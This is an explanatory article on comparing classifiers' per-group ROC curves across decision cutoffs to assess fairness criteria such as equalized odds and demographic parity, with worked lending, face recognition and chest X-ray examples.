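# Using ROC curves to assess a classifier's fairness at every decision cutoff

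## Scores, cutoffs and error rates

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph of how a classifier's results change as its user makes it stricter or more lenient. Doctors, banks and machine learning researchers use it to judge how well a score separates people who will have some outcome from people who will not. Fairness researchers draw a separate curve for each group, such as men and women, and compare the curves. They do this because the usual fairness checks examine a classifier at only one setting, and organisations often change the setting.

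A classifier puts people into two classes, positive and negative. Many do this in two steps. First, a formula or trained model gives each person a score (R), and a higher score means a higher estimated chance of the outcome Y = 1. Then somebody picks a cutoff (t), also called the decision threshold, and everyone with a score above it counts as positive. Hiring software works this way. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four AI models, including GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, score CVs from 0 to 100 against a job description, then turned each score into a label of "fit" or "not fit". To measure the labels' accuracy, they tuned a separate cutoff for each model.

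### One hundred loan applicants

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 and approves anyone above 60. Here Y = 1 means that the applicant repays. To learn how well the rule works, the lender has to know whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so for a trial period it approves all 100 applicants and records who repays.

| Score | Repaid (Y = 1) | Defaulted (Y = 0) | All |
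|---|---|---|---|
| 81–100 | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| 61–80 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| 41–60 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| 0–40 | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sixty of the 100 people repaid, so the base rate is 60%. A cutoff of 60 selects the 50 people in the top two rows, a selection rate of 50%. Those 50 include 42 of the 60 repayers, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 42/60, or 70%. They also include 8 of the 40 defaulters, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 8/40, or 20%. The lender would turn away the other 18 repayers. These are false negatives, and their share of all repayers, 30% here, is always one minus the TPR.

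It is easy to get the denominators wrong. The TPR is a share of the people who repaid, whereas a bank manager is more likely to ask what share of the approved loans came good. That second figure is 42/50, or 84%, and statisticians call it precision. The selection rate, for its part, is an average of the TPR and the FPR, weighted by how many people of each kind there are:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5

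### Why the cutoff moves

For the same score and applicants, the best cutoff depends on how much a default costs the lender relative to what a repaid loan earns. If each repaid loan earns one unit of money and each default loses two, a cutoff of 60 earns 42 − 16 = 26 units, compared with 20 units at a cutoff of 80 and 18 at a cutoff of 40. If a default costs six units, the ratio that the textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses to illustrate lending, only the cutoff of 80 makes money. If a default costs just one unit, 40 is the best of the three cutoffs.

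When the score is a true probability of repayment, p, a loan is worth making if p times the gain exceeds (1 − p) times the loss, which means that p must be above loss / (loss + gain). If the loss is six times the gain, p should be at least 6/7, about 86%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, inferred the ratio of loss to gain from a cutoff already in use. Lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 on the FICO credit score for prime-rate loans, and in American data from 2003 that score corresponded to an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. The paper therefore models a lender for whom a bad loan costs 82/18 times as much as a missed good one, or about 4.6 times. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, expect the relative harm of the two errors to differ between a score that directs punishment and a score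 that directs help.

Limited capacity can override all of these considerations. A hospital has a fixed number of intensive care beds, and an employer can interview only so many people. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) compute one cutoff that best balances missed cases, false alarms and the gap between groups, and another that keeps the number of people selected within the limit. They then apply the stricter of the two. The capacity limit determined the final cutoff in over 80% of the configurations they tested. If the lender above has funds for only 26 loans, its cutoff is 80, even when the costs favour 60.

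Different users of the same score also choose different cutoffs. The Epic Sepsis Model gives hospital patients a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high enough score triggers an alert. Epic recommended a cutoff of 25 for a first evaluation of the model's second version, but each health system chooses its own after testing the model on local patients, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. For American mortgages, written policies have set the cutoffs. HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 10-29* set a minimum credit score of 580 for maximum financing on federally insured loans and limited borrowers with scores between 500 and 579 to 90% of the property's value. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, dropped its minimum score of 620 for new loan files in its Desktop Underwriter software from 16 November 2025 and now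 relies on the software's own risk analysis, according to its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025).

The people who build a score often cannot know what cutoff others will use. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) starts from this problem. A bank's tolerance for risk varies, so the bank would like a score that treats groups alike at any cutoff it might plausibly adopt.

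### Drawing the curve

Moving the lender's cutoff up to 80 and down to 40, and counting again from the table of applicants, gives these rates:

| Cutoff | Approved | TPR | FPR | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 26 | 24/60 = 40% | 2/40 = 5% | 26% |
| 60 | 50 | 42/60 = 70% | 8/40 = 20% | 50% |
| 40 | 72 | 54/60 = 90% | 18/40 = 45% | 72% |

The ROC curve plots the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The three cutoffs become the points (0.05, 0.40), (0.20, 0.70) and (0.45, 0.90). The two extreme cutoffs add the curve's endpoints. A cutoff of 100 approves nobody, so both rates are zero and the point is (0, 0), the bottom left corner. A cutoff below everyone's score approves everybody, so both rates are one and the point is (1, 1), the top right corner. Joining the five points gives the curve, and a finer score would add more points between them. As the cutoff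 falls, the point can only move up or to the right, because approving more people never lowers either rate. Neither axis shows the cutoff, so each point needs a label if readers are to know which cutoff produced it.

The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right shows the results of approving applicants at random. A lender that ignored the score and approved each applicant with a probability of 30% would, on average, approve 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters. Other probabilities give the other points on the line. A useful score has a curve above the diagonal, and a perfect score's curve would pass through the top left corner, where the lender approves every repayer and no defaulter.

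The area under the curve, or AUC, reduces the graph to one number, which is 0.815 for this lender. It is also the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. We can check this from the table. Sixty repayers and 40 defaulters make 2,400 possible pairs. The repayer is in the higher row in 1,752 of them, and the two share a row in 408. Counting each tie as half, as Vogel and colleagues do in their formula, gives 1,956 out of 2,400, or 0.815. Scores assigned by lottery have an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores have an AUC of 1.

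The curve and its area do not depend on the base rate, because each axis is a rate among people with the same outcome. Suppose 400 defaulters had applied instead of 40, with their scores spread in the same way. The FPR at each cutoff and the curve would not change. At a cutoff of 60, however, the selection rate would fall from 50% to about 27% and the share of approved loans that are repaid would fall from 84% to 34%, neither of which a ROC curve shows on its own.

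### Four definitions of fairness

The 100 applicants are group a. A second group, b, also has 100 members, of whom 40 repaid and 60 defaulted. At a cutoff of 60, the lender approves 28 of group b's repayers and 12 of its defaulters. Whether that is fair to group b depends on the definition of fairness. In the formulas below, P stands for probability, A for a person's group, and the vertical bar for "among people with".

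Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates:

P(R > t | A = a) = P(R > t | A = b)

The lender fails, because it approves 50% of group a and 40% of group b.

Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates:

P(R > t | Y = 1, A = a) = P(R > t | Y = 1, A = b)

The lender meets this criterion because it approves 42 of the 60 applicants who would repay in one group and 28 of the 40 in the other, or 70% of each. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed the criterion, describe it as requiring that people who pay back their loans have an equal chance of getting one.

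Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds equal false positive rates, so the equation has to hold for both outcomes:

P(R > t | Y = y, A = a) = P(R > t | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The lender passes again, with rates of 8/40 and 12/60, both 20%. A lender with perfect foresight would also pass, but it would approve 60% of one group and 40% of the other, failing demographic parity by a wider margin than the real lender does. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in demographic parity.

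Each of these three definitions applies to a single cutoff t. A lender that satisfies equalized odds at a cutoff of 60 may violate it at 80, and the figures for group b do not rule that out.

Calibration within groups is a different sort of requirement, because it concerns the score before anyone applies a cutoff. With the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it asks that

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

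If a score is calibrated, 70% of the people in a group who score 0.7 should repay. In group a, 18 of the 24 applicants with scores from 61 to 80 repaid, or 75%, which a calibrated score could produce for that band. Calibration concerns how often people with the same score repay, whereas equalized odds compares the scores of people in different groups who had the same outcome. An imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both when base rates differ.

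### Which error harms the person

In the lending example, Y = 1 is favorable to the applicant, and the harmful error is the false negative, refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid. In court, by contrast, Y = 1 often means that a defendant reoffends, and a score above the cutoff can lead to detention. The harmful error is then the false positive, which can mean detaining someone who would not have reoffended.

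Analysts choose which outcome to code as Y = 1, and their choices differ. Kallus and Zhou use Y = 1 for the good outcome even with data on reoffending, so their positives are people who did not reoffend. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, codes a loan default as Y = 1 and warns that commercial credit scores usually run in the opposite direction, with high numbers for low risk. Barocas and colleagues call this inversion a frequent source of confusion.

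The choice of coding changes what equal opportunity compares, as the lender's table shows. Let Y = 1 now mean default, and let "positive" mean that the lender refuses the loan. The lender refuses the same 50 people as before, including 32 of the 40 defaulters, for a TPR of 80%, and 18 of the 60 repayers, for an FPR of 30%. Equal opportunity now compares the share of defaulters refused in each group. It leaves out the repayers who were refused, because they now count towards the FPR. Equalized odds gives the same result under either coding because it compares both rates.

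### The four score distributions

Two groups and two outcomes make four sets of people: the repayers of group a, the defaulters of group a, and the same two for group b. Each set has its own distribution of scores. Kallus and Zhou write the share of a set with scores at or below t as

F(t) = P(R ≤ t | Y = y, A = a)

with one such function for each combination of outcome and group. A TPR is the part of a repayers' distribution that lies above the cutoff, and an FPR is the part of a defaulters' distribution that lies above it. Charpentier draws an example for default risk, with default as Y = 1, in which a cutoff of 60% leaves 66.3% of one distribution and 9.6% of the other on its upper side. Those two shares are one point on the ROC curve.

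Fairness measures differ in which of the four distributions they compare. Equal opportunity compares the repayers of group a with the repayers of group b at one cutoff. The ROC curve of a single group compares its own repayers with its own defaulters at every cutoff. A measure can also compare the repayers of one group with the defaulters of the other. Vogel and colleagues show that earlier fairness measures based on the AUC all compare either pairs of these four distributions or mixtures of them. A group's selection rate also involves a mixture, because it is calculated over repayers and defaulters together, in proportions set by the group's base rate.

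## One ROC curve for each group

A group's ROC curve has one point for each cutoff. For group a, the point at cutoff t is

C_a(t) = (FPR_a(t), TPR_a(t))

Group b has its own curve, C_b(t). Each point on either curve corresponds to a cutoff, and whether a score satisfies equalized odds depends on those cutoffs as well as on the curves.

### Identical curves

At a single cutoff, equalized odds means that C_a(t) and C_b(t) are the same point. Hardt and colleagues also define equalized odds for a score as a whole, which must be statistically independent of group among people with the same outcome. A score meets this definition exactly when C_a(t) = C_b(t) for every t, in which case they call the curves identical.

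The proof uses the functions F(t) defined earlier. One minus FPR_a(t) is F(t) for group a's negatives, the share who score t or lower, and one minus TPR_a(t) is the same share among its positives. The values of F(t) at every t determine the whole distribution. So if the two groups' points agree at every cutoff, their negatives have the same distribution of scores and so do their positives, which is what independence requires. Conversely, if the distributions are the same, equal shares of the two groups' negatives score above any t, as do equal shares of their positives, so the points agree.

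A lender with such a score can pick any common cutoff and satisfy equalized odds. The guarantee extends to any other rule that uses the score alone. If the lender approves everyone above 80, refers those scoring 61 to 80 to a loan officer and refuses the rest, the same share of repayers in each group will reach the officer, but the guarantee does not cover the officer's decisions.

Real distributions are never exactly equal, but near-equality still limits the damage. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) considers a score from 0 to 1 and averages the sizes of the TPR gap and the FPR gap at cutoff t. Suppose the two groups' probability densities differ by at most ε₀ at any score among negatives, and by at most ε₁ among positives. Then

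average gap at t ≤ ½ (ε₀ + ε₁) × min(t, 1 − t)

The gap at t is the difference accumulated over all scores above t. It also equals the difference accumulated below t, so the narrower of these two score ranges limits the gap. The bound is loosest at a cutoff of 0.5. If ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.2, the average gap is at most 10 percentage points at that cutoff and at most 2 points at a cutoff of 0.9.

### Matching curves

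An ordinary ROC plot doesn't show the cutoff t. The ROC display in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, takes the false positive rates, true positive rates and AUC as inputs, but not the cutoffs. Two groups' curves can therefore lie on top of each other even though the groups reach each point at different cutoffs. Hardt and colleagues call curves that trace the same line "matching". Matching curves are identical only if both groups also reach each point at the same cutoff.

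A made-up score shows how large the difference can be. In group a, the negatives' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the positives' scores one with mean 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. In group b, both distributions sit half a point lower, with means of −0.5 and 1. The positives are 1.5 points above the negatives in each group, so both AUCs are 0.856 and the two curves coincide. At any one cutoff, however, the groups have different error rates:

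| Cutoff | TPR, a | TPR, b | TPR gap | FPR, a | FPR, b | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 84.1% | 9.2 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 15.0 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 19.1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 15.0 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 |

If this were a credit score with a cutoff of 1, the lender would approve 69% of the people in group a who would repay and 50% of those in group b. It would also approve 16% of group a's defaulters and 7% of group b's. The curves coincide because group b's rates at any cutoff t equal group a's rates at t + 0.5, so C_b(t) = C_a(t + 0.5). In the table, for example, group b's rates at 0.5 are the same as group a's at 1.

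A group's ROC curve depends only on the order in which its members rank. If a lender openly subtracted half a point from every applicant in group b because of their group, the order within group b would stay the same, and so would its curve. Halving group b's positive scores, or making any other change that keeps its members in order, would also leave the curve unchanged.

A shift can also arise without any such penalty. Suppose the base rate is 60% in group a and about 41% in group b. With these normal distributions, any given score then corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both groups, such as about 69% for a score of 1. Hardt and colleagues construct a score of this kind, whose curves match but are not identical. It is the best available predictor in their example, but they warn that matching curves do not make a score non-discriminatory.

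Other researchers have noticed this problem. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) mentions in passing that group curves can overlap despite disparate impacts. In *ROC and calibration plots for binary predictions in python*, Wheeler (2021) presents a tool for plotting group curves and warns that an FPR of 0.1 might correspond to a predicted probability of 30% in one group and 40% in another. However, *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) assumes, for its graphical illustrations, a classifier that is "not biased" because it has the same ROC curve for both groups. This reasoning is sound for equalized odds if each cutoff also gives the same point on both curves. If only the lines have to match, the half-point shift would also count as "not biased".

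### The trap in face recognition and chest X-rays

Face recognition software gives a pair of photographs a similarity score. A pair is a positive if it shows the same person and a negative if it shows two different people. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) tested four such programs on 53,231 police mugshots of African-American and white people. Two programs had a better ROC curve for white people, and the other two had a better one for African-Americans. Someone comparing only the curves might conclude that the direction of any bias depended on the program.

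The pattern was much more consistent at a fixed cutoff. All four programs had a higher FPR for African-Americans, meaning that they more often wrongly matched photographs of two different people. They also generally had a higher TPR for them. African-American pairs scored higher whether or not the two photographs showed the same person. A user would have needed a different cutoff for each group to reach an FPR of 1 in 10,000 in both.

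Krishnapriya and colleagues conclude that ROC curves are not an appropriate way to compare accuracy across demographic groups. This seems too sweeping, because their main objection is that the curves don't show the cutoffs, and they say that anyone comparing groups needs to note them.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports a similar case. A model that detects disease in chest X-rays had largely consistent AUCs and similarly shaped curves across patient groups. The researchers then applied a single cutoff, chosen to give an FPR of 20% over the whole patient population, and Black patients' TPR and FPR shifted relative to the other groups'. When they resampled the test patients to correct for racial imbalance, age differences and disease prevalence, the shift disappeared for the label "no finding", though smaller shifts remained for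 pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). At least part of the shift therefore came from the mix of patients in the test data, but the error rates in the original population were still unequal.

### Putting the cutoffs back

An evaluator can fix this without new data by calculating each group's TPR and FPR at a chosen list of cutoffs, preferably including those that users are likely to adopt. The list must be the same for all groups. Software often takes its cutoffs from the scores that occur in each group, so the lists will differ.

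The next step is to mark these points on the group curves, label them, and draw a straight line between the two groups' points for each cutoff. The line's width is the FPR gap and its height is the TPR gap. If the curves match at every cutoff, each line shrinks to a dot. In the shifted example, the line for a cutoff of 1 runs from (0.07, 0.50) to (0.16, 0.69), even though the two curves look like one.

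The US standards institute NIST used this method in an annex to its *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019). One experiment searched a gallery of 800,000 Black and 800,000 white men aged 20 to 40. For each algorithm, the annex plots the rate of missed matches against the rate of false matches, with one curve for each group and grey lines joining the points of equal cutoff. NIST chose cutoffs that give particular false positive rates among white men, such as 3% and 30%, so the other end of each grey line shows the error rates for Black men at the same cutoff. For its more recent *FRTE Demographics* table, NIST fixes one cutoff per algorithm and measures false matches by age, sex and region of birth. This compares the groups at the same cutoff but doesn't show how they compare at others.

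A second graph takes the cutoff as its horizontal axis and plots two lines:

TPR gap(t) = TPR_a(t) − TPR_b(t)

FPR gap(t) = FPR_a(t) − FPR_b(t)

If the score satisfies equalized odds at every cutoff, both lines stay at zero. In the shifted example, both are hump-shaped. The FPR gap peaks at 19.7 percentage points at a cutoff of −0.25, and the TPR gap reaches the same height at 1.25. A strict lender therefore creates a disparity mainly among people who would repay, and a lenient one mainly among people who would default. Plotting the gaps with their signs helps because the disadvantage shifts from one group to the other where a line crosses zero.

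The greatest height of either line, ignoring its sign, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Krishnapriya and colleagues used the corresponding test and found statistically significant differences between the racial groups for both kinds of pair. With millions of pairs, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap and the cutoff at which it occurs are more informative. The lines are also less reliable at the ends of the graph, where few pairs may have scores. One program's miss rates for the two groups crossed at a cutoff of about 0.5, but few pairs had scores near there, and the researchers called the crossing noisy and far from any cutoff used in practice.

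### Lower curves, crossing curves and shifts

If group b's curve is below group a's everywhere except at the corners, the score separates positives from negatives less well in group b. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The negatives have a mean of 0 in both groups, and the positives have a mean of 1.5 in group a and 1 in group b. A cutoff of 1 then gives both groups an FPR of 16%, but TPRs of 69% and 50%. Because the curves meet only at the corners, the classifier cannot satisfy equalized odds anywhere else, whether the groups share a cutoff or have separate ones.

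Hardt and colleagues found that the ROC curves differed between groups in a sample of about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. The scores predicted default more accurately for white borrowers than for Asian, Hispanic and Black borrowers. They stress that a lower curve shows only that the scores are less predictive for a group, and is not evidence that the group defaults more often.

The group with the lower curve also doesn't necessarily have the lower TPR at a given cutoff. Two of the four face recognition programs had a lower curve for African-Americans, yet missed a smaller share of genuine African-American matches at the cutoffs of practical interest. African-Americans' scores were shifted upward enough to outweigh the poorer separation between genuine and false matches.

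If the two groups' curves cross, the score works better for one group at strict cutoffs and for the other at lenient ones. This can happen when one group's scores are more spread out. For example, suppose scores are normally distributed, and negatives in both groups have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Positives in both groups have a mean of 1.5, but their standard deviation is 1 in group a and 2 in group b. The curves cross at a cutoff of 1.5, where both groups have a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 7%. At a cutoff of 2.5, the TPR is 31% in group b and 16% in group a. At 0.5, it is 69% in group b and 84% in group a.

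In that example, the groups reach the crossing point at the same cutoff, so a lender could satisfy equalized odds there by using that cutoff for everyone. Usually the groups reach it at different cutoffs. Charpentier also points out that operating at the crossing point could force acceptance rates that are far too low or too high.

Shifting all of one group's scores by the same amount doesn't change its ROC curve, but it moves each cutoff to a different point on the curve. If the groups differ only by such a shift, the group with higher scores has higher true positive and false positive rates at every cutoff, so both gaps have the same sign. Higher scores help a group of loan applicants, but they expose people in police photographs to more false matches.

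A score therefore violates equalized odds if the groups' ROC curves differ, but it can also violate them when the curves coincide.

### Fairlearn's group ROC plot

Fairlearn, an open-source Python package for assessing and improving model fairness, has a function for drawing these graphs, `plot_roc_curve_by_group`. The function is a recent addition, and in June 2026 Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* was still labeled as a development version, 0.15.0.dev0. The function draws one curve per group and gives each group's AUC. By default, it also draws a curve for the whole dataset and the diagonal for random guessing. Users can set the title and choose which label counts as positive, but the function has no option for marking the cutoffs.

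According to the documentation, overlapping curves "indicate similar ranking performance". This is correct if ranking means the order within each group. The documentation has no warning that error rates at a common cutoff may still differ. If a user entered scores from the half-point shift, the function would draw two overlapping curves with AUCs of about 0.856. The curve for the whole dataset would give little sign of the difference in error rates, since its AUC would be 0.848 if the groups had equal sizes and base rates.

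Fairlearn's worked example *Plotting ROC curves by sensitive feature* trains a decision tree to predict which diabetes patients will return to hospital, and then shows how to plot the curves for African-American and white patients only. Their AUCs, 0.625 and 0.619, are close, but that doesn't show that the model treats the two groups alike. The page gives no TPR or FPR at any cutoff, so a reader can't tell whether a hospital that flagged everyone above, say, 0.5 would catch the same share of returning patients in each group. The page also suggests tuning the cutoff separately for each group, which a user could hardly do without first finding out which cutoff produces each point on the curves.

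Users can add the marked points and joining lines themselves, because the function returns an ordinary Matplotlib graph, and Fairlearn's `MetricFrame` can calculate the rates by group. The group ROC plots in H2O, a machine learning platform, and in Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.plots.abroca_plot* need the same extra work because they have no setting for marking cutoffs. The Holistic AI plot does highlight the area between two groups' curves, but that area is zero for a pure shift.

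### Systems that answer only yes or no

Some systems give no score. For example, a recruiter might ask a language model whether an applicant suits a job and receive only a yes or a no. Each group then has a single point, its FPR and TPR, instead of an ROC curve. If the groups' points coincide, the system satisfies equalized odds at its current setting, but we can't tell whether it would at a stricter one.

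If the two groups' points differ, their positions can help show whether the system separates good from bad applicants less well in one group. Suppose that group a's point is (0.20, 0.70). Overturning a random half of the refusals in group a would move its point halfway to the top right corner, to (0.60, 0.85). Overturning a random half of the acceptances would move it halfway to the bottom left corner, to (0.10, 0.35). Hardt and colleagues show that random overrides can reach every point in the triangle between group a's point and those two corners. If group b's point is inside this triangle, the system separates good from bad applicants less well in group b, since its results there are no better than group a's after random overrides. If group b's point is outside the triangle, up and to the right or down and to the left of group a's, a shift along one shared curve may explain the difference.

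*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* uses a similar argument. With "no finding" as the positive label, a false positive is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. Across under-served groups, a higher FPR went with a lower false negative rate. Random noise would tend to raise both, so the paper concludes that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these patients. The pattern rules out noise as the whole explanation, but a shift combined with poorer separation could also produce it, as the face recognition results show.

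To see more than one point, an auditor has to get something like a score out of the system. With a language model there are several ways to try:

- Ask for a number instead of a verdict, as Ul Haq and colleagues did with CVs. If the model mostly answers in multiples of ten, the curve will have few points.
- Use the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes", if the supplier makes it available.
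- Ask the same question many times, with the model's random variation switched on, and use the share of yes answers as the score.
- Vary the strictness of the instruction, for example from "accept only outstanding candidates" to "reject only clearly unsuitable ones", and plot a pair of points for each version. An applicant may pass the strict version and fail the lenient one, so these points need not form a proper ROC curve, but the gap between the groups under each instruction is still meaningful.

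A model may classify people differently when it outputs a numerical score than when it outputs a yes or no. To check this, the auditor can plot each group's point from the original yes-or-no outputs alongside the new curves. If a single cutoff on the new score comes close to reproducing both groups' points, the curves are a reasonable guide to the deployed system. If no cutoff does, the curves describe a different classifier from the deployed one.

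## Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds on the ROC graph

At any given cutoff, each group is one point on the ROC graph. Equal opportunity holds when the two points are at the same height. The groups' false positive rates are equal when the points lie on the same vertical line. Equalized odds requires both, so the two points must coincide, as Hardt and colleagues note. Demographic parity is harder to see on the graph because a group's selection rate also depends on its base rate, which neither axis shows.

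The lines that join the two groups' points at a common cutoff make the first two criteria easy to check. Suppose the positives' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 in both groups, and the negatives' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 in group a and 0.5 in group b, all with a standard deviation of 1. At a cutoff of 1, the points are (0.16, 0.69) and (0.31, 0.69), so the line between them is horizontal. The same is true at every other cutoff, so the score always satisfies equal opportunity, even though group b's defaulters are more likely to get a loan than group a's at every cutoff. If the groups differed only in their positives' scores, every joining line would be vertical.

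The meaning of a horizontal line depends on which outcome is coded as Y = 1. Recoding the lender's data so that Y = 1 means default moves a point at (FPR, TPR) to (1 − TPR, 1 − FPR), so horizontal lines become vertical. The names of the criteria also vary. Charpentier uses "equality of opportunity" both for equal true positive rates alone and for equality of both rates, so the formula is a safer guide than the name.

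### Selection rates and base rates

Everyone above the cutoff is either a positive or a negative, so a group's selection rate is the average of its TPR and FPR, weighted by its base rate, as it was for the lender's first 100 applicants. For group a, with a base rate of p_a:

S_a(t) = p_a × TPR_a(t) + (1 − p_a) × FPR_a(t)

The ROC graph shows the two error rates but not p_a. So two lenders could have the same pair of group curves, with the same cutoffs at the same points, and only one of them might satisfy demographic parity.

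An analyst who knows the base rates can add selection rates to the graph. For a fixed selection rate S, the formula rearranges into a straight line:

TPR = S/p − ((1 − p)/p) × FPR

At a selection rate of 40%, the line for a group with a base rate of 50% runs from (0, 0.8) to (0.8, 0). The line for a group with a base rate of 30% is steeper and runs from (0.14, 1) to (0.57, 0). The lines cross on the diagonal at (0.4, 0.4), the point for a lender that approves 40% of applicants at random. Demographic parity at this selection rate requires each group's point to lie on its own line.

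A common objection to the criterion is that it allows careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other. A lender could approve 40% of group a carefully, with a point near the top left end of that group's line, and 40% of group b by lottery. The textbook chapter *Classification* has a similar example, in which a company hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another at the same rate. The second group's recruits then perform worse on average, which gives that group a poor track record. This can happen without malice if the company has more experience, or more data, with the first group.

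### The selection gap when the curves are identical

If the group curves are identical, both groups have the same TPR and FPR at any common cutoff. Subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

S_a − S_b = [p_a × TPR + (1 − p_a) × FPR] − [p_b × TPR + (1 − p_b) × FPR]

= (p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR)

When two groups share a point on the ROC graph, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in their base rates multiplied by the point's height above the diagonal (TPR minus FPR). With base rates of 50% and 30%, a TPR of 69% and an FPR of 16%, the gap is 0.20 × 0.53 = 0.106, or about 11 percentage points.

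Those error rates come from a score whose negatives have a mean of 0 and whose positives have a mean of 1.5 in both groups, with a cutoff of 1. Moving the cutoff gives:

| Cutoff | TPR | FPR | Selected, a | Selected, b | Gap in points | b's rate ÷ a's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 50% | 72% | 63% | 9 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 69% | 16% | 43% | 32% | 11 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 31% | 2% | 17% | 11% | 6 | 0.65 |
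| 3 | 7% | 0.1% | 3% | 2% | 1 | 0.62 |

The last two columns show the worst disparity at different cutoffs. The gap in points shrinks at strict cutoffs because the lender approves so few people. The ratio keeps falling toward the ratio of the base rates, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, because almost everyone above a very strict cutoff is a repayer. Some researchers accept a ratio of 0.8 or more, which they relate to an "80 percent rule" in discussions of disparate impact. That is the legal term for a neutral practice that harms one group more than another. This score would pass such a test at a cutoff of 0.5, where the ratio is 0.81, and fail it at 1, even though it satisfies equalized odds at both.

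### When the criteria can hold together

The product (p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR) is zero only if one of its factors is zero. A score can therefore satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity at every cutoff only if the groups have equal base rates or TPR equals FPR at every cutoff. In the second case, the ROC curve is the diagonal and the score is no better than random selection. If base rates differ, both criteria can still hold at a single cutoff where the groups' shared curve touches the diagonal, but a useful score's curve normally does so only at the corners, where the lender approves everyone or no one.

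*Classification* contains a proof of the same result that compares the probability of each score instead of the share of people above each cutoff. That proof works only when Y has two values. With three outcomes, a useful score can satisfy both criteria even when base rates differ. For example, borrowers might default, pay late or pay on time, with late payers' scores distributed like an even mixture of defaulters' and punctual payers' scores. A group with 20% defaulters, 60% late payers and 20% punctual payers then has the same selection rate at every cutoff as a group with 40% defaulters, 20% late payers and 40% punctual payers.

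Equal opportunity alone is compatible with demographic parity, but satisfying both means accepting more false positives. If the base rates are 50% in group a and 30% in group b, and group a has a TPR of 69% and an FPR of 16%, group b needs the same TPR and an FPR of 31%. In general, at these base rates, group b's FPR must equal 2/7 of the TPR plus 5/7 of group a's FPR. A score could meet this condition at every cutoff if two in seven of group b's defaulters scored like repayers. A lender would have little reason to want such a score, because it would be worse at spotting defaulters in group b.

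Calibration within groups generally conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ, and it also conflicts with demographic parity. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes all three kinds of criteria as mutually incompatible except in trivial cases.

### Plotting one group's selection rate against the other's

A different graph shows whether demographic parity holds at every cutoff. It has S_a(t) on the horizontal axis and S_b(t) on the vertical axis, with one point for each common cutoff. If the selection rates are equal at every cutoff, all the points are on the diagonal. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, cutoffs of 0, 1 and 2 give the points (0.72, 0.63), (0.43, 0.32) and (0.17, 0.11). All three are below the diagonal because group b has the lower selection rate at each cutoff.

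Unlike a ROC curve, this plot doesn't require outcomes, so a lender can draw it from its applicants' scores, without a trial period of approving everyone.

The points all lie on the diagonal exactly when the two groups have the same distribution of scores. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, call this condition strong demographic parity. For a score from 0 to 1, they measure departures from it by averaging the absolute selection gap over all cutoffs. They prove that this average is zero only if the distributions are the same. It also equals the smallest average distance one group's scores would have to move to reproduce the other group's distribution. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) uses the same average under the name "threshold invariant demographic parity".

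The plot is itself a kind of ROC curve, with membership of group b in place of the outcome Y = 1. The area under it is the chance that a random member of group b scores above a random member of group a, which is 0.43 in the example. Pereira Barata, Takes and colleagues (2021) use this area as their measure in *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity*. They treat 0.5 as complete fairness and replace any value below it with the value equally far above it, so they would report 0.43 as 0.57.

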